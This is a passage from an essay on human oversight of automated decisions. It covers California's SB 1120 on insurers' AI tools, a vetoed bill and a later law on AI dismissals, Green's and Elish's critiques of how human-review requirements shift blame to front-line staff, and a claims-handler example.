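California responded to such cases with SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025. It covers health plans and disability insurers that use AI or other software to decide whether treatment is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or modify care based on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may do so, after considering the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the individual circumstances. Regulators can inspect the tools, and insurers must periodically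 review how well the tools perform.

SB 1120 specifies what the reviewer must consider, which is more useful than requiring only a human signature. A log could show whether a physician opened the medical history before denying a claim, and a batch of 50 denials in ten seconds would be hard to defend. But the statute does not set a minimum review time or require insurers to measure how often physicians correctly disagree with the software. A physician could open every document and still follow the software's recommendation by habit.

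California took longer to legislate on dismissals. In October 2025, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 7, which would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss workers. The state's law on dismissals by AI alone followed in September 2026. A ban of this kind is likely to lead to disputes like the one Uber lost in Amsterdam, because an employer can add a manager's approval and say that AI did not act alone. The ban's effect will depend on how much the manager has to do before approving a decision.

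### Who takes the blame

Two academic critics doubt that requirements for human review protect people at all. One is Green, whose 2022 study of 41 oversight policies, discussed earlier, concluded that people generally could not do what the policies required. The study, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, distinguishes three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions made solely by software, some require that officials keep the discretion to override the software, and some require meaningful human involvement.

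Green's second objection is more serious because better training would not resolve it. He argues that promising human oversight makes it easier to adopt a flawed system, since officials can point to the person who is supposed to catch its mistakes. Responsibility then shifts from the agency and its vendor to front-line staff. Green proposes two stages of institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and provide evidence that the planned human review works. The public could then examine the proposal and approve or reject it.

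In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named the shift of blame to human operators after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame for a failure despite having had limited control, and this protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish drew on the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447. Early accounts of both concentrated on the operators' mistakes more than on the automated systems that had confused them.

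A later case has features of a crumple zone, although the human operator was not blameless. In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. US investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber's safety procedures, its poor oversight of drivers and its failure to deal with the complacency that comes from watching automation. Prosecutors did not charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

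The claims handler could end up in a comparable position over 360 euros. The vendor chose the model, and the insurer chose the screen and the workload, but the handler's name is in the log. If the screen showed only 1,840, a bound and signed approval would make the handler easier to blame without giving them a better chance to notice the error. Subpostmasters in the Horizon scandal faced a harsher version of this when they had to answer for shortfalls in accounts that others could alter. Jarmak advises assigning responsibility only where control exists.

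A good reply to the critics is that someone harmed by a decision may have nobody to appeal to if no named person is responsible for it. They cannot explain to software that a letter was misread, and a vendor may refuse to talk to its customer's customers. The GDPR's right to human intervention rests on this idea. The figures in the UnitedHealth complaint, if they are right, suggest that an appeal to a person with the power to reverse a decision can greatly help the few who make one.

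Green's evidence undermines routine approval more than it undermines this kind of responsibility. A person who hears an appeal receives new information and a reason to look closely at one case, while a handler working through a queue sees hundreds of proposals that are mostly correct. Someone other than the person who approved a decision can also answer for it. The insurer could name a claims manager who can reverse payments, change the screen and reduce the handlers' workload, and give the traveller that manager's contact details.
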